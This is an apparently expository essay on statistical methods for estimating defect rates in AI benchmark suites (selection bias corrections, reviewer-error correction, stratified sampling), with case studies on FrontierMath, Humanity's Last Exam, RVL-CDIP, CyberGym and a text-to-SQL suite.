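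Kawano and colleagues ran a larger test on census survey records of about 1.5 million people in California. They estimated the share with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. Their convenience samples had about 74,000 people and over- or under-represented people depending on their income relative to the poverty line. The correction models could use only age, race and sex. The researchers set the raw bias at three levels to match the errors earlier work found in online opt-in polls, from good polls to the worst. They also drew a random sample about a tenth as large.

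The table gives the typical error for an area (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true value is in brackets.

| Method | Raw bias of 3 points | Raw bias of 6 points | Raw bias of 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience sample with selection weights | 4.1 (86%) | 6.1 (61%) | 18.3 (3%) |
| Outcome model that also uses estimated selection probabilities | 3.5 (78%) | 5.7 (38%) | 17.7 (0%) |
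| Outcome model fitted to the random sample alone | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) |
| Both samples, with weights that also use the outcome | 2.2 (95%) | 2.4 (94%) | 4.0 (77%) |

When the raw bias was small, the corrected convenience samples were more accurate than the much smaller random sample. When the bias was 6 points, they had no clear advantage, and when it was 19 points, their error was about three times the random sample's. Their intervals were too narrow even in the best case. An auditor rarely knows which of the three columns applies.

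The best method used health coverage itself to estimate the weights, which was possible because the researchers knew the coverage of everyone in the random sample. The equivalent in an audit is to check the reference sample for defects instead of only noting its features. This takes more work but makes the old sample far more useful. (Kawano and colleagues did not simulate a doubly robust estimator.)

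### When selection depends on the defect

A selection model drops the second condition and tries to estimate how strongly the defect itself affected selection. Liu and colleagues use this version:

$$\pi(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\alpha+\beta x+\gamma y)}$$

If *γ* is zero, the second condition holds. If *γ* is 0.8, a defective record's odds of being checked are 0.45 times those of a sound record with the same features.

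To estimate *γ* without knowing which unchecked records are defective, the auditor must rely on exact assumptions about the shape of the model or on an instrument. An instrument is a feature that helps predict defects but does not directly affect which records the auditor checks. Suppose the 300 records from human scorers in the example come from two versions of the scoring instructions, 150 from each, and the auditor didn't know the version when choosing records.

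| Invented figures | Records | Checked and defective | Checked and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 150 | 12 | 21 |
| New instructions | 150 | 4 | 43 |

The auditor checked fewer records made with the old instructions, which also had more defects. If the version itself did not affect which records were checked, the shortage must come from the auditor avoiding defective records. Let each checked defective record stand for *a* records and each checked sound one for *b*. Each version has 150 records, so 12*a* + 21*b* = 150 for the old instructions and 4*a* + 43*b* = 150 for the new. This gives *a* = 7.6 and *b* = 2.8, so the 16 defective records found represent about 122, or 41% of the 300. That is close to the true rate of 40%, while the unweighted rate was 20%.

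The estimate depends heavily on the assumed reason for the shortage of transcripts with the old instructions. If those transcripts were simply slower to open, the shortage has nothing to do with defects, and weighting each version by its share gives a rate of 22% from the same 80 records. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. If three of the sound records had come from the old instructions instead of the new, the equations would have given 33%.

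Liu and colleagues had similar results. In their simulations, selection models removed almost all of the bias, but the data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. The selection models were still less accurate than the raw sample when people who would say yes were more likely to take part. Their typical error, from bias and chance together, was 29% to 34% of the true value, compared with 17% for the raw sample, because the random error they added outweighed the reduction in bias.

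The researchers then applied the method to a Spanish survey on mood during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used self-rated health as the instrument, assuming it affected mood but not participation. Of the 584 people recruited through online advertisements, 43.9% reported a good mood. The selection models lowered this estimate to about 30%, with a standard error of about 14 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 58%. The estimate of *γ* was not statistically different from zero.

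The size of the correction also varies by question. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, estimated the correlation between people's reluctance to respond and their answers, which ranged from about zero to 0.5. The correction mattered for a few questions about attitudes but was negligible for most. In an audit, a selection model would need a separate estimate for each kind of defect.

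### Reporting a range of assumptions

West, Little and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples*, object to the best-known selection model, which the economist James Heckman proposed in the 1970s. It requires individual data on the unselected cases and unverifiable assumptions about excluded features. West and colleagues prefer to vary the assumed strength of selection and show how the results change.

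In their approach, selection depends on a mixture of the outcome and its best prediction from the recorded features, and a parameter *φ* sets the outcome's share. At *φ* = 0, selection depends on the outcome only through the features, so the second condition holds, while at *φ* = 1 it depends on the outcome itself. The data can't determine *φ*, so the analyst does a sensitivity analysis, calculating the result for several values of *φ*.

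An auditor can use a simpler parameter, the ratio *λ* of a defective record's chance of being checked to a sound record's chance. In the example, the defect rate for program-scored records stays at 5%, and *λ* varies only for human-scored records. The 16 defective and 64 sound records found among the checked human-scored records imply a defect rate of 1/(1 + 4*λ*) for that group.

| Chance of checking a defective human-scored record, relative to a sound one | Defect rate of the human-scored group | Defect rate of all 1,000 records |
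|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 6.8% |
| 1 (second condition holds) | 20% | 9.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13.5% |
| 0.375 | 40% | 15.5% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 18.5% |

If the tolerable rate is 12%, the weighted estimate stays below it as long as the ratio is above 0.63. The auditor can then explain why a preference for sound records strong enough to push the ratio below 0.63 is or isn't plausible. The table leaves out sampling error, so a full report would give an interval for each row.

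The weak point is the choice of range. A narrow range can hide the problem, while a wide one approaches the worst-case bounds, here 1.7% to 91.7%. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) criticises this kind of analysis because analysts set the parameters ad hoc, which can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Outside knowledge can help set the range. *Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025) based its range of selection strengths on advice from the medical aid organisation ALIMA. An AI auditor could ask the people who chose the records how they chose them, or compare an earlier convenience sample with a full review of the same records.

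### Extending a selective audit

An auditor can correct the sample instead of the estimate, by adding some records and dropping others. Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, developed a method for this that keeps as much of the earlier audit work as possible.

The method takes a recorded value that may be wrong, such as a test score, and groups records by a background feature, such as the scoring method. Within each group, the auditor should have checked the same share of records for every recorded value. Suppose the human-scored group contains 100 recorded successes and 200 recorded failures, and the auditor has checked 60 of the successes (60%) and 20 of the failures (10%). Dropping 40 of the checked successes and reviewing 20 more failures brings both shares to 20%. If the auditor dropped nothing, they would have to review 100 more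 failures. If they dropped 50 successes, they would need no more reviews but would have only 30 checked records left.

With many groups and values, a computer searches for the best combination. The auditor sets the maximum number of records to add and to drop, and the program minimises the deviance, a measure of how far the sample is from equal shares:

$$D=2\sum_{i,j,k} n_{ijk}\log\frac{n_{ijk}}{\hat n_{ijk}}$$

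Here *n<sub>ijk</sub>* is the number of records with recorded value *i*, group *j* and audit status *k* (checked or not), and *n̂<sub>ijk</sub>* is the number there would be if the shares were equal. The search often gets stuck on a poor solution, so the program repeats it from many random starting points. It accepts the result if the deviance is below a cut-off from a standard chi-square test. The auditor then randomly selects which records to add or drop within each combination of value and group, and applies post-stratification to the final sample.

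In simulations with 10,000 records, of which 300 had already been audited, the method greatly reduced the bias, though a little remained when the original selection was very uneven. The estimated standard errors were 6% to 50% too large for the main estimates, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

Boeschoten and colleagues also applied the method in official statistics, to a register of about 2 million business establishments whose economic sector might be recorded wrongly. An audit, or agreement between several data sources, had already settled the sector of 173,617 of them. To get an acceptable sample, the researchers had to drop 144,000 (83%) of these and add 1,200 others. Real estate and science were still under-represented.

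The method needs its own version of the second condition. Among records with the same recorded value and group, the original selection must be unrelated to the true value. The simulations were designed to meet this condition. A low deviance can't confirm it, because the deviance formula doesn't include the true values.

Newly drawn records can test it, however. In the example where the auditor skipped the long transcripts, 104 of the 220 unchecked human-scored records are defective. A random draw of 40 of them would typically contain about 19 defects, or 47%, compared with 20% in the original 80. The auditor would see that the old sample was misleading. Applying the new rate to the 220 unchecked records and adding the 16 defects already found would give about 120 defects in the group, which is correct.

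### The case for models and the case for random selection

Statisticians disagree about how much to rely on models. Those who favour design-based inference rely on random selection instead. As West and colleagues explain, random selection with known probabilities makes a sample match the population on average for every variable, including ones that nobody recorded. A model can adjust only for the features it contains. In the example, a random sample would, on average, have included long transcripts in the right proportion even if the auditor had never thought about length.

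Model-based statisticians reply that real surveys seldom achieve this ideal, because many people don't respond. Chen and colleagues cite a task force of American pollsters that concluded that inference from any survey, random or not, relies partly on modelling assumptions. Weights can also make an estimate unstable. In *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples*, Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022) argue that a few extreme weights can make design-based estimates inefficient, especially in small samples. They propose predicting the outcome for every unit in the population instead, with the estimated selection probability as one of the predictors. This can help when two checked records each stand for 350, because a model can also draw on what the auditor found in similar records.

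The argument about nonresponse is weaker for AI test records. An auditor with access to the files can open any record drawn at random, whereas a pollster can't make people answer. Missing files and restricted access create the same problem as nonresponse, but an auditor who has the full archive has little reason to rely on a model of selection.

Models can still make estimates from a random sample more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having an AI model rate every item and people rate a subsample, then combining the two sets of ratings with a doubly robust estimator. Because the researchers decide how to draw the subsample, they know the selection probabilities. Poor AI ratings then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

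## What if the reviewers miss defects or disagree about them?

The methods described so far assume that the auditor judges each checked record correctly. Neither selecting records at random nor checking more of them ensures that the auditor will notice a wrong answer key.

### Correcting for reviewer error

Two numbers describe how often a reviewer is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of defective records that the reviewer calls defective, and specificity is the share of sound records that the reviewer calls sound. The reviewer can be a person, a panel or a program.

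Suppose 20% of a large set of records are defective, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% checks a random sample of 400. The sample should contain about 80 defective records, of which the reviewer catches 56, and 320 sound ones, of which the reviewer wrongly rejects 16. The reviewer therefore reports 72 defects, or 18%. In general, if *p* is the true defect rate, the observed rate *q* is

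$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

where *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The misses and the false alarms nearly cancel out in this example, but that depends on the true rate. With a true rate of 1%, the same reviewer would report 5.7%, almost all of it false alarms, and with a true rate of 60% the reviewer would report 44%.

To recover the true rate, we collect the terms that contain *p*, which gives *q* = (1 − *Sp*) + *p*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1), and solve:

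$$\hat p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives 0.13 divided by 0.65, which is 20%. The formula fails if the reviewer rejects sound records as often as defective ones, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. It can also give a negative rate when the reviewer reports fewer defects than the assumed false alarms alone would produce. This happens either by chance in sampling or because the assumed specificity is too low.

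The auditor rarely knows the sensitivity and specificity and has to estimate them from records whose status is already settled. Suppose an expert panel has identified 40 defective and 200 sound records, and the auditor mixes them unannounced into the reviewer's work. The reviewer catches 28 of the 40 and accepts 190 of the 200. The standard error of the corrected rate is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

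where *n* is the sample size, *m*<sub>1</sub> the number of known defective records and *m*<sub>0</sub> the number of known sound ones. The next table adds these sources of uncertainty one at a time.

| Calculation (400 records, 72 reported defects) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18% | 14.2% to 21.8% |
| Corrected, sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 20% | 14.2% to 25.8% |
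| Corrected, sensitivity estimated from 40 records | 20% | 12.7% to 27.3% |
| Corrected, specificity also estimated, from 200 records | 20% | 11.8% to 28.2% |

The corrected interval is more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one. Increasing the sample from 400 records to 4,000 would narrow it only to between 14% and 26%, because the auditor would still know little about the reviewer's accuracy. Testing the reviewer on four times as many known records would narrow it almost as much, to between 13.5% and 26.5%, and would take 720 more reviews instead of 3,600.

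The correction assumes the reviewer performs equally well on the known records and on the sample. Defects that an auditor plants by altering sound items may be easier to spot than natural ones. A panel can supply natural defects, but only those someone has already found. Both methods tend to overstate sensitivity, which makes the corrected rate too low.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss defects. If an auditor checks 59 random records and finds no defects, the upper limit of 4.95% applies only to defects the reviewer would have caught. If the reviewer catches 70% of defects, the limit on all defects is 4.95% divided by 0.7, or 7.1%. The auditor would need 85 clean records rather than 59 to bring that limit below 5%.

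### How the number of reviewers changes the rate

Auditors often assign several reviewers to each item and need a rule for resolving disagreements. The choice of rule can change the reported rate more than the sample size does. The table shows results for three reviewers like the one above, working independently on a suite in which 20% of items are defective.

| An item counts as defective if | Defective items caught | Sound items rejected | Rate reported |
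|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 97% | 14% | 31% |
| At least two object | 78% | 1% | 16% |
| All three object | 34% | almost none | 7% |

OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench tasks used the one-objection rule, which partly explains why it removed 68.3% of them. None of the three rules is right for every purpose. The one-objection rule suits an auditor who wants to delete every doubtful item and can tolerate losing sound ones, but it overstates the defect rate here by half.

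Real reviewers are seldom independent. If all three have the same training and overlook the same 30% of defects, their combined sensitivity is still 70%. They would also agree on those defects, so high agreement doesn't establish that the verdicts are correct.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) is a suite of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then had a random subsample reviewed again, and the second reviews found errors requiring correction in about 1 problem in 20.

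Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a page about the suite, gave a very different figure on 11 May 2026, reporting that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released a new version of the suite on 12 June and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

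| Part of the suite | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Whole suite | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Chance in sampling can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Even if the 2024 subsample had only 20 problems, a random draw of that size from a suite with 42% errors would contain one error or none only about 3 times in 10,000.

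Epoch added problems to the suite after the first review, but the newer problems would have to be far worse than the older ones to account for the difference. If half of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 dated from 2024 and 5% of those were faulty, about 80% of the other half would have to be faulty.

The definition of an error may have changed too. The 2024 figure covers errors "requiring correction", the May notice refers to fatal ones, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes those fixed in June as "small but critical". Taken literally, a fatal error is a narrower category than an error requiring correction, so the wording gives no reason to expect a higher count. But a team already revising a suite may fix ambiguities that an earlier reviewer would have let pass.

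The reviewers' tools changed most. In 2024 none of the six models Epoch tested could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence of an error. By June 2026 the best model solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of Tier 4 in the corrected version. When a model that strong disagrees with the key, a mathematician has good reason to work through the problem again. If the problems and the definition had stayed the same and the 2024 reviewers had raised no false alarms, their sensitivity would have been only 12%, meaning they missed seven errors in eight. The true figure was probably higher, since the other changes may explain part of the gap, but the second reviews very likely missed many errors.

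Scores rose for all models after the corrections, while the ranking stayed similar. We would expect this if the old keys had marked correct answers as wrong. But it doesn't independently confirm the corrections, because AI models helped find the errors. If several models make the same mistake and a reviewer adopts their answer as the new key, their scores also rise. The human review protects against this only where the mathematicians worked out the answer themselves.

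The 42% could also be too low. Any error that both the AI-assisted review and the mathematicians missed is still in the suite. To estimate how many remain, Epoch could give a random sample of the corrected problems to mathematicians who haven't seen the keys, and test those reviewers on some of the errors it has already found.

### Humanity's Last Exam: 15%, 18%, 25% or 29%

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions from over a hundred academic subjects. Its makers accepted an exact-answer question for review only if every leading AI model they tried failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered it correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). About 13,000 questions passed this filter. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, shows that reviewers reduced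 these to 6,000 candidates before the final selection.

A question with a wrong answer key easily passes such a filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. The human reviewers were the main protection against wrong keys, but the makers did not expect them to fully verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. Many of the questions need graduate-level knowledge, so the review's sensitivity was probably low.

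In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos's *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that it used independent experts and Crow, an agent that searches scientific papers. They found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29%. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of 149 questions.

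The makers of the suite got lower figures. Before the release, they had experts check a sample of 300 questions, and the question writers could reply to any objection. They used the results to remove or revise similar questions throughout the suite, then audited a new sample of 300. Drawing a new sample was sound practice because rechecking the first 300 would have shown only whether the repairs to those questions had worked. The experts' final rate of disagreement with the official answers was 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%, and Phan and colleagues report that this would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

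| Review | Subjects | What counts against a question | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' second audit | All | Experts disagree, after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Makers' targeted review | Biology, chemistry, health | Experts disagree, after peer review | about 18% |
| The same review, recounted | Biology, chemistry, health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts the answer | about 29% |

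Most of the difference between 15.4% and 29% disappears when the makers use similar subjects and a similar rule. The change of subjects accounts for about 3 points and the one-dissenter rule for 7, leaving about 4. Nobody can say whether those 4 points come from errors one side missed or sound questions the other rejected, because the groups of questions and the definition still differ slightly.

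Phan and colleagues argue that the one-dissenter rule flags too many questions. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. But the dissenter may also be the only reviewer who knows of a paper that contradicts the answer. A reply from the question's author can raise specificity by clearing up a reviewer's misunderstanding, but it can also lower sensitivity if it persuasively defends a wrong answer. Authors had reasons to defend their questions, because the makers offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper.

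The dispute is also about what counts as a defect. Phan and colleagues say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options, and that others draw on the question writers' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature. A reviewer who looks for published support may reject both kinds even if the official answer is right. But the makers' own rules require an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept. Under those rules, FutureHouse's "nuanced" questions would arguably be defective too, and the rate for its 321 questions would be about 50%. *HLE-Verified* separates errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution, which matters because a flawed solution doesn't affect scores if its final answer is right.

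Even the lowest of these figures is high for someone deciding whether to rely on the suite. If the makers drew their 300 questions at random, the 95% interval for a rate of 15.4% is about 11% to 20%. Even 11% is more than twice a tolerable rate of 5%.

### RVL-CDIP: reading all 400,000 labels

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use it to train and test models that sort documents into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven volunteer undergraduates spent about two years judging whether every page met the criteria for its labeled category. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, or 11.5% if the cases the reviewers remained unsure about count as errors.

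Software can search for wrong labels much faster than reviewers can. A common method, confident learning, trains a model on the labels and flags pages where the model's prediction confidently contradicts the label. It works when errors are rare and scattered. In RVL-CDIP they are frequent and follow patterns, so a model learns them too. Larson and Leach describe a placeholder page that reads "image not available online" and belongs to none of the categories. Most copies are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels put all 54 copies in the test set into that category. For the 43 copies with that label, the prediction matches the wrong label, so the software would not flag them.

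The best published model agrees with the labels on 98.8% of test pages, so it disagrees on only 1.2%. If about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, its sensitivity as an error detector would be at most 11%, even though it looks like an excellent classifier.

In the human review, the project lead rechecked every label that a student rejected or was unsure about, but only a sample of those that a student accepted. This removes false alarms more reliably than it finds missed errors, so under these criteria the 10.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

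The researchers also had 1,500 pages from five categories judged more than once and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.74, which researchers usually call substantial. If the judgements were simply yes or no and about 12% of these pages had wrong labels, as the full review suggests, two reviewers would have agreed on about 94% of pages and disagreed on the other 6%, half the share that had wrong labels.

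Reviewers disagree partly because the creators of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of its categories. Larson and Leach wrote their own, based on what each category mostly contained. Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they first reviewed and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget". The opposite decision would have been just as defensible and would have added about 1,250 errors, or 0.3 percentage points, to the total. The boundary between letters and memos matters more, because they found that 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong, and most of the letters they relabelled became memos.

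An earlier study by the same group allows a rare comparison between a sample and a full review. The group sampled 1,000 training pages in each category and estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong, not counting pages that fit several categories. The full review of the training pages put the figure at 9.0%. The difference of 0.9 points is about twice the sampling error of 0.4. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns they would miss in a sample. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and the reviewers recognised the inconsistency only after reading many pages of both. The criteria also changed during the two years, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, the 0.9-point difference is small compared with the gap in FrontierMath.

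### Faults in the audit itself

Auditors increasingly use programs to test suites, and a fault in the program can create or hide a finding without being visible in the reported numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults they made while auditing five safety suites with two AI models. Their program edited the test items and measured how the scores changed. Changing a question's format should not affect the score, but changing its meaning usually should.

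Some edits never reached the model because the editing program changed the style of the answer labels in a field that the new scoring program didn't read. On two of the suites, every prompt with this edit was identical to the original. The team's check found almost no such failures because it examined the prompts of an older scoring program. An auditor who saw only the results would have concluded that the scores were stable when the label style changed.

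Another fault was that the program marked an answer incorrect whenever it didn't find an expected pattern in the text. This happened to 56% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a suite about common misconceptions. An edit that changed the style of the answers could therefore change the score even if the model's choices stayed the same.

Li and colleagues introduced a third fault while repairing the first. The new code requested probabilities only for the model's most likely next words. When the words it needed were not among them, it treated their probability as zero, and the measured effect of the edits fell to exactly zero. The team noticed this only because they inspected the raw probabilities after the rerun. They also found that their uncertainty calculation had separated each edited item from its original, which made the intervals too wide. Their main measure also penalised BBQ, a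 suite on social bias, when a fair model correctly gave the same answer after an edit.

This is one case study with two small models, and Li and colleagues don't claim to know how common such faults are. None of their ten combinations of model and suite could have reached the status they call confirmatory, because they had not yet implemented two of their six required checks.

A program whose edits never reach the model has zero sensitivity, in the Rogan-Gladen correction's sense, to the problems those edits should expose, and no sample size can compensate for that. An auditor can catch this kind of fault with little effort by running the program on a few items with known defects before the audit and again after every repair to the code.

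## How should a limited number of expert reviews be spent?

An auditor with 150 expert reviews could use them all on suspicious records and find many defects, or on random records and estimate the defect rate. A stratified sample can do both. A program or AI reviewer flags suspicious records, and the auditor then draws one random sample from the flagged records and another from the unflagged ones. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling because an automated check of every record comes before expert review of a few.

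### Checking flagged and unflagged records

Suppose a scan flags 100 of 1,000 test records. Experts check 50 of the flagged records and 100 of the unflagged ones.

| Invented figures | Records | Checked | Defects found | Rate found | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 80 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 42 | | 98 |

Weighting each stratum by its size gives 98 defects, or 9.8%. Pooling the two samples would give 42 out of 150, or 28%, because flagged records make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the population.

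The variance of the estimate is the sum of one term for each stratum *h*, where *W<sub>h</sub>* is the stratum's share of the population, *N<sub>h</sub>* its size and *n<sub>h</sub>* the number of records checked:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h-1}$$

The flagged records contribute 0.16 squared percentage points to the variance of the estimate, and the unflagged records contribute 1.43. The standard error is therefore 1.26 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 points either way. About 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged records, even though few of them are defective. Each checked unflagged record represents nine records, so finding one more defect among them adds 0.9 points to the estimate. Each checked flagged record represents two, so one more defect there adds 0.2 points.

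The margin of 2.5 points is too small on the upper side, because the formula is inaccurate when the sample contains only two defects. The exact binomial interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. If 7.0% of the unflagged records were defective, the rate for the whole set would be about 14%. A report should therefore give the exact interval for the unflagged records next to the overall estimate.

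A simple random sample of 150 would typically have found 15 defects instead of 42, with a margin of 4.4 points. To bring the margin down to 2.5 points, the auditor would have needed about 360 random records.

### Weights from known probabilities

The same estimate follows from the probability of selection, *π<sub>i</sub>*, of each record:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

As before, *A* is the set of checked records and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a defective one. The probability *π<sub>i</sub>* is one in two for flagged records and one in nine for unflagged ones, so the sum is 40 × 2 + 2 × 9, or 98. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this inverse-probability estimator in 1952. It is unbiased because a defective record enters the sum with probability *π<sub>i</sub>* and then counts as 1/*π<sub>i</sub>*, so its average contribution over all possible samples is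 one. The auditor has set these probabilities here, whereas an auditor who repairs a convenience sample has to estimate them.

The formula also works without strata. If the scan gives each record a suspicion score, the auditor can make the probability of selection rise with the score, as long as no record's probability is zero or very small.

### Neyman's rule

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of reviews, *n*, among strata to get the most precise estimate. Each stratum's share should be proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

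$$n_h=n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k},\qquad \sigma_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

One more review in a stratum reduces the variance by roughly *W<sub>h</sub>*²*σ<sub>h</sub>*²/*n<sub>h</sub>*². Moving a review from a stratum where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger makes the estimate more precise. The reductions are equal across strata when *n<sub>h</sub>* is proportional to *N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>*.

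In the example, that product is 100 × 0.4 = 40 for the flagged records and 900 × 0.14 = 126 for the unflagged ones, so the rule assigns 36 of the 150 reviews to flagged records and 114 to unflagged ones. The table compares this split with others.

| Flagged checked | Unflagged checked | Defects the auditor should expect to find | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 135 | 15 | 2.7 points |
| 36 (Neyman) | 114 | 31 | 2.4 points |
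| 50 | 100 | 42 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 50 | 81 | 3.4 points |

The margin barely changes across the first three rows. An auditor who also wants to find defects to repair can therefore check more flagged records than the rule suggests and lose little precision. Checking all 100 flagged records widens the margin by about one point and nearly doubles the number of defects found.

The rule requires defect rates that the auditor doesn't know yet, so the auditor has to estimate them from a pilot or an earlier audit. If the auditor assumes that all unflagged records are sound, their standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns them no reviews. Setting a minimum number of reviews for every stratum prevents this.

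### The CyberGym audit

CyberGym is a suite of 1,507 hacking tasks. In its main setting, an AI agent receives a program's source code and a description of a known security flaw. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined whether the description, the fix and the program versions in each task all concern the same flaw. An AI model labeled every task twice. The two labels matched on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

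Two rounds of the same model can agree on a wrong label, so Ding and Wu drew a stratified random sample of 90 of the 1,400 tasks. Two reviewers examined each sampled task without seeing its label.

| AI label | Tasks | Checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and fix concern a different flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
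| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated fix | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels in the 1,400 tasks. Reviewers checked 90 tasks and found two wrong labels, both in a stratum of 149 tasks where they had checked 25, so the weighted rate is 149/1,400 × 2/25. The unweighted rate of 2/90, or 2.2%, gives that stratum too much weight, because reviewers checked one in six of its tasks, compared with one in 28 in the largest stratum.

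The largest stratum adds nothing to this estimate because the reviewers found no errors in the 40 tasks they checked from it. Ding and Wu used the approximation 3/*n* to put the upper limit on that stratum's error rate at 7.5%. The exact hypergeometric limit is 7.1%, which means the AI model could have wrongly passed as many as 80 inconsistent tasks there, several times the 12 errors in the estimate. Ding and Wu therefore warn against reading 0.85% as an upper bound.

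The usual variance formula would understate this uncertainty because it assigns zero variance to a stratum without observed errors. It would give the 0.85% estimate a margin of only about 1 point, but a single error among the 40 would have raised the estimate to 2.9%.

If Ding and Wu had divided the 90 reviews in proportion to stratum size, the largest stratum would have received 73, and a clean result would have lowered its limit to about 4%. But only about ten reviews would have gone to the stratum where they found the two errors. The design they used was better for checking the tasks they had labelled as faulty than for finding faults they had missed.

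In the two smallest strata, reviewers checked three of nine tasks and four of ten, and found every label correct. At 95% confidence, each stratum could still contain as many as four wrong labels. These strata hardly affect the total, but a claim about either category would need a full review, which would have taken only 12 more tasks across the two.

The 0.85% also leaves out the 107 tasks to which the AI model gave two different labels. These were probably among the hardest to label, and the experts rejected both labels for four of them.

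A second part of the study had no expert sample. Ding and Wu examined a run in which an agent based on the model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks, and used a program and an AI model to judge whether each passing input had triggered the intended flaw. Counting only the inputs judged to have done so lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. They note that the verdicts still need independent validation. Experts could validate a stratified sample, and most of their reviews should go to the 1,187 accepted inputs, because even a low error rate there would mean many wrong verdicts.

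### An audit of text-to-SQL answer keys

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) audits Spider-Realistic, a suite of 508 questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. The paper studies systems that decline to answer when unsure and guarantee a maximum rate of wrong answers. That guarantee depends on labels marking which answers are wrong, and defective reference queries make some of those labels incorrect.

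The researchers had run four AI models on the suite and compared their answers with the reference queries on many test databases. An AI reviewer then examined the rejected answers. It suspected a defective reference query in 73 questions and did not flag the query in another 130. For the remaining 305 questions, the test had rejected no answers, so the reviewer had nothing to examine.

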